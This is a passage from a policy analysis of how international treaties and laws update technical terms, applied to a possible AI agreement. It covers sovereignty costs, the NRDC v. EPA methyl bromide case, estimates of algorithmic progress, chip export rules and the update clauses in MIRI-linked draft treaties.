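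If the treaty has binding votes and no opt-out, the leading state will comply when outvoted, because leaving would be worse. Its expected loss is 20 percent of 50, or 10. That is more than 8, so it prefers the slow route. The lagging state's expected loss is only 1.5, so it strongly prefers the vote.

An opt-out lowers the leading state's cost to 6, so it now prefers the faster procedure too. But each time it opts out, the lagging state remains exposed to the danger the update was meant to reduce. This happens with 20 percent of updates and adds 1.6 to the lagging state's cost.

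The drafters could instead make votes harder to win. If a stricter rule halved the leading state's chance of losing a vote, that state's cost would be 5 without any opt-out. The rule would also block 10 percent of updates, which would add 0.8 to the lagging state's cost.

| Procedure | Leading state's cost | Lagging state's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amendment | 8 | 8 |
| Binding vote | 10 | 1.5 |
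| Binding vote with an opt-out | 6 | 3.1 |
| Stricter binding vote | 5 | 2.3 |

With these numbers, the stricter vote suits both states better than the opt-out, but different numbers could easily change that. If opting out cost the leading state only 10, its expected cost with an opt-out would be 2, and it would insist on having one.

A low sovereignty cost can also be a bad sign for the treaty, because it may mean that states can easily leave. If leaving cost the leading state only 20, its expected cost would be 4, but the agreement would lose its most important member the first time that state lost a vote. Trade restrictions like those in the ozone treaty prevent this by making departure expensive. This also raises the sovereignty cost, so governments may resist the restrictions as strongly as they resist the voting rule.

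The model uses averages, but governments may worry more about a single ruinous decision, particularly on security, where Bradley and Kelley consider the sovereignty costs of delegation especially high. It also assumes that states comply, opt out or leave openly. Helfer (2007), in *Nonconsensual International Lawmaking*, argues that a state that objects to a rule it never accepted is most likely to stay in the treaty and not comply. If other states cannot detect violations, cheating may be the least burdensome response, which would keep the sovereignty cost small but also leave the treaty with little value.

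### What happens at home

A vote in a treaty body does not necessarily change a country's domestic law. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, learned this when it challenged the 2005 exemptions for the fumigant methyl bromide.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed that the United States had a critical need for 8,942 tonnes. They allowed 7,659 tonnes of new production, with the rest to come from existing stocks. Their decision also called on each party to apply criteria from an earlier meeting, which allowed new production only if stocks could not meet the need and users had taken all feasible steps to reduce that need. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) authorised the full 7,659 tonnes and also let other users draw on the stocks.

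The evidence suggested that American stocks were at least as large as the entire critical need, so a strict reading of the criteria might have allowed little or no new production. NRDC's expert expected the new production to cause more than 10 deaths and more than 2,000 cases of non-fatal skin cancer.

NRDC argued that the EPA had violated the parties' decisions and therefore American law. Writing for a federal appeals court in Washington, Judge Randolph (2006) rejected this argument in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency*. The Clean Air Act required exemptions to be consistent with the protocol, but he ruled that the parties' later decisions were not "law" under the act and that federal courts could not enforce them. The protocol said only that the parties would agree on critical uses, which he called an "agreement to agree".

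He also saw a constitutional problem. If the decisions were law, Congress had either given lawmaking power to an international body or allowed changes to a treaty without the Senate's approval. He imagined the United States ratifying a treaty with France and Germany to save fuel. If the three countries' representatives later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, he argued, nobody would think American law had changed. He preferred to treat the decisions as political commitments, which other governments could enforce through negotiation.

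The ruling did not settle the status of adjustments. Both sides agreed that the decisions on exemptions were not adjustments, and Congress had defined the protocol to include "adjustments adopted by the Parties". The ruling might therefore not apply to a new limit adopted by adjustment. But if the definition covers future adjustments, it lets an international meeting change American law, which worried the court. A later court could uphold that arrangement, strike it down, or read the definition as covering only adjustments that existed when Congress passed the law.

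The constitutional passage may carry limited weight. The case note *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency. 464 F.3d 1* (2017) describes it as dicta, meaning remarks not necessary to the decision. A second judge, Harry Edwards, agreed with the result but stressed that the holding was "precise and limited".

Congress had been more cautious about methyl bromide. It told the EPA to follow the protocol's phase-out schedule as it stood on 21 October 1998 and to be no stricter. If the parties had later used an adjustment to set an earlier deadline, that deadline would have bound the United States internationally, but the EPA could not have imposed it under that provision.

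A reasonable argument for this caution is that Congress has less control over international organisations than over the American agencies it delegates to, whose budgets it sets and whose officials it can question. Zaring's *Sovereignty mismatch and the new administrative law* quotes the legal scholar Julian Ku, who points out that international organisations are largely independent of such controls.

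Britain gives its parliament less control over this kind of change. The government must normally put a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it, and the House of Commons can block ratification. But an annex change that takes effect without ratification generally avoids this procedure. Ministers then apply the change through regulations, which Parliament very rarely rejects. Since 2015, British shipping law has also let ministers write regulations that refer to an international rule as amended from time to time, so later changes to the rule can apply in Britain without new regulations.

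In the European Union, member governments usually agree on the EU's position before a treaty body adopts a binding change. The European Parliament has a right to information at that stage but no vote. It may get more power when the EU enacts the change. For example, it can object to the Commission's text when the change is to the dual-use export list.

British ministers usually have a majority in the House of Commons, so Parliament would probably have approved most of the changes anyway. The loss of legislative control is greater in the United States, where the president's opponents often control at least one house of Congress. The Senate cared enough about this control to demand a vote on the 1997 missile defence agreements.

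For an AI agreement, a legislature could reduce the problem by approving a range in advance. It might authorise the government to apply any compute threshold between two stated figures, and require a new law for any threshold outside that range. Updates within the range would be quick, and legislators would know the limits of what they had agreed to. American courts would also have less reason to worry about delegation, though they might still object to an international body choosing the figure.

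### The dispute over consent

International lawyers disagree about how much of this loss of sovereignty states should accept. Helfer describes a trade-off between participation and compliance. If a treaty binds only the states that ratify it, some of the states causing the problem will stay out. If it binds states without their approval, more of them may ignore it, since no world police force can make them comply.

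His most dramatic example of lawmaking without consent followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. Only four states had ratified the 1999 convention on terrorism financing, which was not yet in force. Less than three weeks after the attacks, the UN Security Council made the convention's main provisions binding on all 191 UN members. No ordinary treaty could have done this nearly as fast. But the Council's five permanent members each have a veto, so the Council could not have imposed the rule on the most powerful states against their will.

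A common reply is that states bound by a vote consented by accepting the voting procedure when they joined. Helfer cites the German lawyer Christian Tomuschat, who called such advance consent "a pure legal fiction", because a state cannot know what future majorities will decide. Tomuschat's objection is strong when a body has open-ended powers, but weaker for a narrow annex, where a state can at least foresee what kind of rule might change. Helfer's more practical answer is that a state can still refuse to comply, whatever it agreed to years earlier.

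Helfer thinks the trade-off depends on the problem. Governments may want to block terrorist financing as long as others do too, because one country with weak controls can endanger the rest. With pollution, each country gains by leaving the costly cuts to others, so binding rules need outside pressure or rewards to work. An AI limit could resemble either problem. If governments thought a dangerous model threatened the country that developed it as much as any other, they would have a reason to comply when their rivals did. If they mainly saw a chance to get ahead, they would be tempted to cheat.

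Guzman makes the strongest case against requiring consent. A rule that needs every state's agreement can pass only if it leaves none worse off, so states miss many changes that would benefit them as a group. If an update benefits nine states by 10 units each and harms a tenth by 40, the tenth will refuse it even though the group would gain 50 overall. Guzman adds that few people would want a national parliament to require unanimity, and that a rule can be worth having even if some states break it. The ban on war crimes, for example, has not ended them but is still useful if it makes them less common.

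The nine states gain 90 between them, so they could pay the tenth 45 and still be better off. The ozone fund works roughly like this. Guzman accepts that compensation is possible in principle, but argues that it becomes much harder to arrange as the number of states grows. That seems right for a trade round with 150 members, but less convincing for an AI agreement whose main terms depend on two or three governments. Those governments might still find it hard to put a price on a military advantage.

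The comparison with national parliaments is also incomplete, because a state can often leave a treaty, while a voter who loses an election cannot normally take their town out of the country. Guzman proposes that states give more weight to non-binding standards from international organisations and tribunals, not that they create a world legislature. Such standards would do little to restrain a state determined to exceed a limit.

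In a 2014 article on the decay of consent, Nico Krisch argues that the need to solve global problems is putting pressure on the rule that states are bound only by what they consent to. He finds that decisions move more often to informal groups or powerful states acting alone than to treaty bodies that vote by majority. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a good example, because its members responded to Russia's veto by writing parallel export control lists. A government that insists on a veto may therefore end up with less influence than it would have had in a vote.

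Benvenisti and Downs (2014), in *Comment on Nico Krisch, The Decay of Consent*, doubt that consent protected weaker states much. They cite the lawyer Joseph Weiler, who compared most states' consent to a treaty with a computer user's consent to an operating system upgrade. In both cases, refusing is possible but hardly practical. If they are right, many smaller countries would lose little by giving up a formal veto, and might even gain influence from a vote in which each state counted equally. The countries with most to lose would be those whose refusal currently matters, including the leading AI powers.

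Jutta Brunnée proposed a less drastic solution in a 2002 article on environmental treaties, which Helfer quotes. She agreed that ordinary treaty-making is "too sluggish" for environmental problems, but saw regular conferences of the parties as a way to develop rules faster while preserving a form of consent. Governments attend, negotiate and usually decide by consensus, so a new rule rarely surprises them. The ozone treaty's record of consensus supports her view.

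The weakness of this solution is that agreement among diplomats preserves the government's consent but not necessarily the legislature's. In NRDC's case, the American court refused to enforce the decisions on methyl bromide even though all 189 parties, including the United States, had agreed to them.

### What each safeguard gives up

Drafters can lower the sovereignty cost without restoring the veto, but each method sacrifices some speed or coverage.

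| Safeguard | What it protects against | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Double majority or weighted vote | Losing votes on important interests | Updates that one group opposes |
| Opt-out | Having to comply with an unwelcome rule | Coverage, especially if a leading state opts out |
| Limit on what counts as technical | Major changes without parliament's approval | Speed for the terms that matter most |
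| Expiry date | Lasting effects of a bad decision | Continuity |
| Withdrawal | An intolerable decision | The departing state's participation in the whole treaty |

Weighted votes can protect a single state, whereas a double majority like the ozone treaty's protects groups of states. Helfer describes a rule at the International Monetary Fund under which certain amendments bind every member if three fifths of the members, holding 85 percent of the votes, approve. The United States holds more than 15 percent of the votes, so it can block such an amendment alone. An AI agreement with similar weights might attract the leading states, but they would be the only states to keep a veto.

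Opt-outs are easier to negotiate because they let each government protect itself. But if one leading state could defeat a limit by opting out, a double majority would probably be better.

A restriction to technical matters protects parliaments only if somebody checks that each change is technical, as the test-ban treaty's council does, and checking takes time. Drafters can avoid some disputes over what counts as technical by limiting the size of a change. If a fast procedure could cut a limit by at most 10 percent a year, everyone would know in advance how much it could change. But lowering a limit from 100 to 80 would then take three yearly steps, because the first two would bring it only to 81, and that could be too slow for a fast-moving technology.

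Governments can accept a hurried update more easily if it has an expiry date, because they can let it lapse if it proves wrong. The expiry date also makes the update easier for opponents to end. If all 60 parties to a treaty vote and decisions need a two-thirds majority, opponents need 40 votes to repeal a permanent update but only 21 to block the renewal of one that expires. Expiry dates therefore suit temporary measures taken under uncertainty better than limits that companies need years to meet. Drafters could also put an expiry date on the power to adopt updates by vote, so that governments had to renew it after ten years, for example.

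The right to withdraw limits how much sovereignty a state can lose through any decision, but the protection depends on how easy it is to leave. Bradley and Kelley note that it was fairly simple for the United States to leave an agreement on consular disputes in 2005 because the agreement stood alone. Leaving the European Court of Human Rights is much harder because the court is tied to membership of the Council of Europe. Helfer points out that a departing state also remains responsible for violations it committed before its withdrawal took effect.

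The notice period for withdrawal determines whether a state can avoid an update by leaving the agreement. If an update takes effect after six months and withdrawal requires a year's notice, a state that gives notice on the day it loses the vote must still comply for six months. If withdrawal requires only three months' notice, the state can leave before the update takes effect. A longer notice period gives the other parties more time to respond, but a government that considers the update a threat to its security may not wait for the period to end.

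## How quickly the terms of an AI agreement would go out of date

A state that keeps its veto over updates also has to accept out-of-date terms for longer. In an AI agreement, how much this matters would depend on how quickly the terms go out of date. Four kinds of term would need regular correction.

| Term | What makes it out of date |
|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Developers get the same ability from less training compute, or add ability after training |
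| Chip definition | Manufacturers improve features that the definition leaves out, or design chips to fall just below the limit |
| Capability test | Models reach the top score, or developers train them for the test |
| List of restricted methods | Researchers find other methods with the same effect |

Lists of restricted methods would probably go out of date abruptly at times, rather than at a steady rate. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in 2024. A list written in 2023 would probably have focused on the initial training of language models and missed many of the techniques used to build reasoning models.

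Publishing such a list could also spread the methods on it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the developer Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could have helped other developers. Governments might want to keep some entries secret for the same reason, but companies would then struggle to comply with them.

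### The arithmetic of a fixed threshold

A compute threshold ages more steadily, as better algorithms and data reduce the computation a model needs. Researchers describe this in terms of effective compute, which is the amount of training compute that the old methods would have needed for the same result. If the capability bought by a unit of training compute grows by a factor g each year, a threshold of C FLOP left alone for t years admits models with an effective compute of

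C × gᵗ

Suppose that an agreement sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and that the compute needed to train a given model falls by a factor of 3 each year. After 600 days, the time the Novichok listing took, it would have fallen by a factor of about 6. A developer could then stay under the threshold with a model that would have needed about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP when governments set it. To make the limit as strict as it was originally, governments would have to lower the threshold to about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

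| Value of g | After 30 days | After 360 days | After 600 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 times | 2 times | 3 times |
| 3 | 1.1 times | 3 times | 6 times |
| 10 | 1.2 times | 10 times | 44 times |
| 50 | 1.4 times | 47 times | 620 times |

Recent estimates of g cover almost all of this range. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) has one of the lowest, about 2.1. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about 3, but bases this on the price of running models, not the computation used to train them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of 2 to 6. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of 6, or about 9 for the models with the most efficient methods.

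The highest figure, about 60× per year, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which advocates an international halt to the development of more powerful AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute that any model has needed to reach a given score. This is close to what a regulator would want to know about a dangerous capability, but the result depends on subjective weights for the different scores, and each trend tends to be based on only a few models.

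Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Anson Ho, February 2026) probably gives the best single estimate of g. Ho's best guess is 10, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Unlike most of the other estimates, his is meant to cover all of a model's training, including the later stages. It is still a judgement, since developers often do not disclose how much compute they used, and Ho accepts that one of his own earlier estimates may have been several times too high. A g of 3 is therefore a cautious assumption, and 10 is a central one.

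### Whether a limit would slow the gains

All of these estimates come from a period when developers were also using far more computation. The largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and some improvements are worth more at a larger scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶, an increase that came from scale and required no new invention. The paper estimates that improvements that depend on scale account for 88 percent of the efficiency gains, measured on a logarithmic scale.

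Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that progress would have looked much less dramatic if compute had not grown. So if an agreement stopped training runs from growing, g might fall, perhaps well below 3.

Relying on this would be risky because the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the paper extrapolates from them to 10²³. They also did not measure the gains from better training data. According to Epoch AI's article, models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

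A reporting threshold would probably go out of date faster than a ban set at the same figure, because developers could still train large models and then train small ones on the large models' output, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of its training compute. A ban on runs above the threshold would stop developers from training larger models to distill.

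### Computation after the main training run

The formula relies on training compute as a guide to what a model can do. Compute was a better guide when governments chose their first thresholds. Developers now put much more effort into post-training, in which they refine a model with feedback and practice problems. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. A threshold set between those two amounts of compute would have covered GPT-4.5 but missed GPT-5, which is more capable.

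Users can also get better answers by letting a model compute for longer. Suppose a model took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and normally uses 10¹⁵ FLOP for an answer. Using a thousand times as much on a hard problem would take 10¹⁸ FLOP, about a ten-millionth of the training compute. A threshold based on training compute would not include it.

There is good evidence that these changes sped up progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of capability and found strong signs of acceleration in three. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure showed no acceleration, possibly because models had only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools. Heavier post-training and longer computation arrived within a few months of each other, so the study could not separate their effects.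 The three measures that showed acceleration also relied mainly on programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically.

Drafters could deal with part of the problem by counting post-training computation towards the threshold. They would then have to decide what to do when one company modifies another's model. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, describes draft EU guidance under which the modifying company would take on the duties for the most powerful models only if its changes used more than a third of 10²⁵ FLOP. Computation during use would be much harder to include, because it is spread over millions of requests and nobody knows the total when training ends.

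### Tests that models outgrow

An agreement could avoid some of these problems by testing what models can do, but tests also go out of date. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation launched a reasoning test called ARC-AGI-3. People could solve every part of it, while frontier models scored under 1 percent, according to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). By November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month.

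The test went from almost unsolved to largely solved in about eight months. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules, a replacement that governments proposed on the day of the launch would not yet have taken effect, even if nobody had objected. A treaty would also need to specify how to run a test. With a limit of 80 percent, the same model would be above the limit on one setup and below it on the other.

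METR has had to rebuild its tests. It rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the same work takes a person. On the older set of tests, that length had lately been doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, it would grow about thirtyfold in the 600 days the Novichok listing took. Even if a test's longest task were 30 times as long as any that current models could complete, models would reach it in that time.

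In November 2026 METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, in an update whose full title includes the warning that capabilities "are getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Models did much worse on tasks that called for judgement. For example, METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

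Drafters could make a test last longer by including open-ended work, but people have to mark that work, and rival governments might not accept each other's marks. A test that a computer can score is easier to agree on, but it will probably go out of date sooner because developers can train their models on similar problems.

### If the pace itself rises

METR's study of Anthropic suggests that older estimates of g may already be too low. It found that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. METR is still confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up, and tentatively attributes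 about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's overall range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

METR measured capabilities, not g, the factor by which efficiency gains multiply effective compute each year. But if efficiency gains also came twice as fast, g would rise from 3 to 9, because each year would bring two years' worth of gains. A delay of 600 days would then allow 37 times as much effective compute instead of 6 times. A schedule that cut the threshold to a third every year would hold the limit steady if g were 3, but the limit would still loosen threefold a year if g rose to 9.

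Evaluators can also be late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold, though it agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days after that date, despite having unusually good access to the company's data. If a treaty had used that finding to trigger an update, the deadlines for the update would have started only on publication.

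### Chips designed to fit under the limit

Chip definitions go out of date partly because manufacturers design chips around them. The American export rule of 7 October 2022 covered an AI chip only if it scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The score was the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 and a transfer rate of exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

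About a month later, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which calculated just as fast but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second, so it needed no licence. The US government announced a new rule on 17 October 2023, 375 days after the first, and most of it took effect a month later. The new rule dropped the condition on data transfer and added one on performance relative to the chip's area.

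Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368, just below one of the new limits, 2,400. The score did not account for the chip's fast memory, which made it well suited to running models. The US government began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025. The United States needed no other country's agreement for any of these changes, yet Nvidia adapted much faster than the government did.

The gap between a chip's score and its usefulness may be growing. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while total computing capacity, measured in 8-bit operations, had grown only 2.6 times. A definition that counts operations would miss much of the growth in capacity for running agents.

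### The European and Californian thresholds

The EU AI Act sets a compute threshold and a procedure for changing it. Under Article 51, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has capabilities that may pose a "systemic risk", and the model's developer has extra duties as a result. The European Commission can change the figure through a delegated act, a decision that supplements or amends details of a law. It must first consult experts from the member states. Under Article 97, the change then takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months, and either can revoke the Commission's power at any time.

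This is a quick silence procedure inside the EU. If g is 3, a threshold loosens by a factor of about 1.3 in three months and 1.7 in six.

The Commission has hesitated to use its power to update the threshold. In July 2025 the journalist Luca Bertuzzi (2025) reported for MLex, a regulatory news service, that the Commission would brief governments in September on its plan for an update. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review among the Commission's priorities for 2026. But in April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to an update, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). The threshold dated from 2023, and experts expected tens of models to pass it within months. In the meantime, the EU changed the act by ordinary legislation. The European Parliament and Council's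 *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which simplifies how the act applies, is dated 8 July 2026, less than eight months after the Commission proposed it.

The Commission's hesitation is easier to understand given that the threshold could reasonably move in either direction. France and Germany wanted to raise it to spare local companies. Raising it makes sense if the aim is to cover only the largest models of the day, because the largest training runs grow about fivefold a year. Two years of that growth would justify raising the threshold from 10²⁵ to 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the aim is to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability, the threshold has to fall as training becomes more efficient. With a g of 3, it would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP over the same two years, which is 225 times lower than the first figure.

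*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, recommends regular reviews supported by expert groups. These reviews would help once governments had decided which of the two purposes the figure serves.

California's SB 53, a law on AI safety and transparency signed in September 2025, sets a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, which includes compute used for later fine-tuning. Starting by 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and recommend changes to the legislature, even if nobody has noticed a problem. But the department cannot change the threshold itself, so an update still needs a new law. The EU has a fast procedure for deciding on updates, but no fixed date by which the Commission must use it.

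### How the treaties' delays compare

The table applies the same calculation to the international procedures. The delays have different starting points, so the rows are not a strict ranking. Delays measured from adoption exclude the negotiations before it.

| Procedure or case | Measured from | Days | Growth if g is 3 | Growth if g is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New START commission agreements | Signature | 0 | None | None |
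| Wassenaar changes of 2025, in EU law | Plenary decision | 351 | 2.9 times | 9 times |
| Chemical weapons schedules, no objection | Proposal | 360 | 3 times | 10 times |
| Montreal Protocol, HCFC cap of 1995 | Last date for the proposal | 425 | 3.6 times | 15 times |
| Health Regulations, 2024 amendments | Adoption | 475 | 4.2 times | 20 times |
| Novichok listing | Proposal | 600 | 6 times | 44 times |
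| SOLAS, 2004 amendments | Adoption | 772 | 10 times | 130 times |
| Kigali Amendment, for the first states to ratify | Adoption | 808 | 11 times | 160 times |
| Novichok listing | Salisbury attack | 826 | 12 times | 180 times |
| Typical aviation standard | Proposal | About 970 | 19 times | 460 times |

If governments could tolerate a limit loosening by a factor of two, they would have to complete each update within about 230 days for g = 3, or 110 days for g = 10. Only the joint commission meets either deadline, and its agreements took effect immediately because both governments had already accepted them.

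The time between updates adds to the error. If governments adjust a threshold once a year and each adjustment takes 360 days, the threshold in force is almost two years old just before the next one replaces it. If g is 3, it has loosened about ninefold by then.

However, much of the delay in these treaties is deliberate, because shipowners need time to refit ships and chemical companies need time to change their products. A developer that has not yet started a training run can adapt to a lower compute threshold much faster, so 30 days would probably be enough in an AI agreement where the Chemical Weapons Convention allows 180. It would be harder to shorten the time governments need to evaluate a proposal and change their own laws.

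### Slow updates and poor measures

A faster procedure helps only if the agreement measures roughly the right thing, so that a new number can fix the problem. If developers need only a third as much compute as before for the same ability, governments can cut the threshold to a third. A new number would not have solved the problem of Nvidia's A800 chip. The US government could have lowered the limit on data transfer from 600 gigabytes per second to 300, but Nvidia could then have built a chip that ran at 299. The rule became harder to evade in this way only when the government stopped using data transfer as a condition.

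The way an agreement measures AI capability can matter as much as a long delay in updating it. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of task length extrapolated from METR's tests with figures from real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If task length doubles every four months, a factor of 33 corresponds to about 20 months of progress. Two governments that banned models capable of month-long tasks, but used different measures, could therefore disagree by about 20 months on when the ban began to apply, even if they updated their agreement every week. Neither measure is simply wrong, since messy office work and well-defined test problems require different abilities.

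Definitions in words have the same weakness. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tested the claim that current systems had already reached artificial general intelligence against several definitions of the term. The claim held under a definition based on performance and failed under three others. He did all the scoring himself, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the individual results may change, but the definitions will probably still disagree because they measure different things.

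*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 80 regulatory and technical documents and finds a similar problem with more ordinary terms, as the boundary between a "model" and a "system" is unclear. It proposes that "model" mean the trained parameters and their architecture, and "system" mean the model plus everything around it, such as the interface. Under these definitions, a limit on models would not cover a developer that made its system more dangerous by connecting the same model to better tools.

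The EU AI Act partly compensates for poor measures by letting the Commission classify a model as a systemic risk even if its training compute is below the threshold. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It can also add new benchmarks and indicators through the same procedure that it uses to change the threshold. An international agreement could copy both powers, but states would find them harder to accept than a power to adjust one figure. A government can roughly predict how a lower compute threshold would affect its developers, but the effects of a new measure are harder to predict. Even the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, who could not be bound by a vote, took years to replace their formula for computer performance.

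## Update procedures in draft agreements on advanced AI

An agreement on advanced AI would need ways to change both its numbers and its measures. Two draft treaties linked to MIRI try to provide them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published the first with their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a longer version with a commentary. Both would stop developers from building AI that is much smarter than humans at every cognitive task.

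Both drafts ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of older models above 10²³ FLOP, and they require developers to report any run above 10²² FLOP before it starts. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the 10²⁴ FLOP limit is below what developers were already using in 2025.

### Two drafts with the same limits

The drafts differ in who can change the limits. Article IV of the book's treaty lets the secretariat of a new international agency change them. Under Article XIV, the secretariat needs the approval of a majority of the agency's Executive Council to change definitions and methods of implementation. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China. It decides by consensus, and either member can veto a decision of the treaty's technical body.

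| Matter | Treaty published with the book | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a compute threshold | Secretariat, with a majority of the Council | Technical body, subject to an American or Chinese veto |
| Approving a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Automatic after 30 days without a reply, though the agency can take longer | Written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
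| Exceptions, such as for medical AI | Two thirds of the Council | Technical body, subject to either veto |
| Information about declared runs | Agency keeps it unless it finds a violation | Technical body shares it with the United States and China |

The voting rules in the book's treaty are mismatched, because exempting one model takes more votes than raising the limit for all models. On a council of 15, eight members could raise the general limit to 10²⁵ FLOP, but an exception for a single medical model would need ten.

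The amendment clause in the book's treaty is also unclear about when silence counts as approval. A third of the parties must support considering an amendment, and every party must then accept it. Under the treaty's next paragraph, a proposal that the Council recommends counts as approved unless a party rejects it within 90 days, but the treaty does not specify which proposals this rule covers. Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention has similar rules but reserves the 90-day rule for annexes. If the rule in the book's treaty covers amendments, a state that stays silent could be bound by a new main text that its parliament never saw. If it covers definitions, any one party could reject a change that a Council majority is supposed to be able to make.

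In Scher and colleagues' draft, a technical body "proposes" changes and each power can veto them, but the draft does not specify whether an ordinary change takes effect when neither power responds. If it does, the rule is a silence procedure with two members. If both must approve, either can block a change by ignoring it.

### An emergency cut that lapses

For urgent cases, the draft gives the Director-General, who heads the technical body, an authority that no scientific body has under the older treaties. If inaction would pose a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the compute thresholds, the size of chip clusters that need monitoring, or the boundaries of banned research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it, and either power can block that approval.

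Suppose developers find a new way to combine approved techniques that cuts the compute needed for a given model to a tenth, so that a run of 10²⁴ FLOP can produce a model that used to take 10²⁵. The Director-General lowers all the thresholds tenfold the same day. The United States and China then disagree about whether to keep the change, so the old thresholds return on day 31.

A developer could reach the restored limit quickly. Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips, running at half their maximum speed with 8-bit numbers, perform 10²⁴ operations in about 28 hours. However, the power that wanted to keep the cut could still block any run that the emergency limit would have banned, because its inspectors must approve every run above 10²² FLOP in writing. The other power could do the same in return, and the two might block each other's harmless projects as well.

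This remedy does not work for runs below 10²² FLOP, which need no approval. The draft allows clusters of up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, and Scher and colleagues calculate that such a cluster could reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days. With the new method, that run would match a 10²³ FLOP run at the old efficiency, and nobody would have to report it. The lapse would therefore do the most damage at the reporting threshold, which gets much less attention than the ban.

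The draft also does not state whether the Director-General could order the same cut again on day 31. If the Director-General could, a power that opposed the cut could not end it by refusing an extension. That power could not dismiss the Director-General on its own, since the Council decides by consensus, but it could block a second four-year term. It might also argue that its general veto over the technical body applies from the first day, which would make the 30-day period worthless. A treaty would have to settle both points, because governments would probably not read the clause closely until a dispute had begun.

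The more important choice is which limit applies if the two powers cannot agree. The table compares the draft with two alternatives.

| Rule after 30 days | Limit if the two powers disagree | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Both powers must agree to keep the cut | 10²⁴ FLOP | A necessary cut lapses |
| A council majority can keep the cut | 10²³ FLOP, if the majority wants it | The outvoted power leaves |
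| Both powers must agree to end the cut | 10²³ FLOP | A mistaken cut stays |

Call the chance that the cut is necessary p, the harm from losing a necessary cut L, and the harm from keeping an unnecessary one K. Keeping the cut by default is better if

p × L > (1 − p) × K

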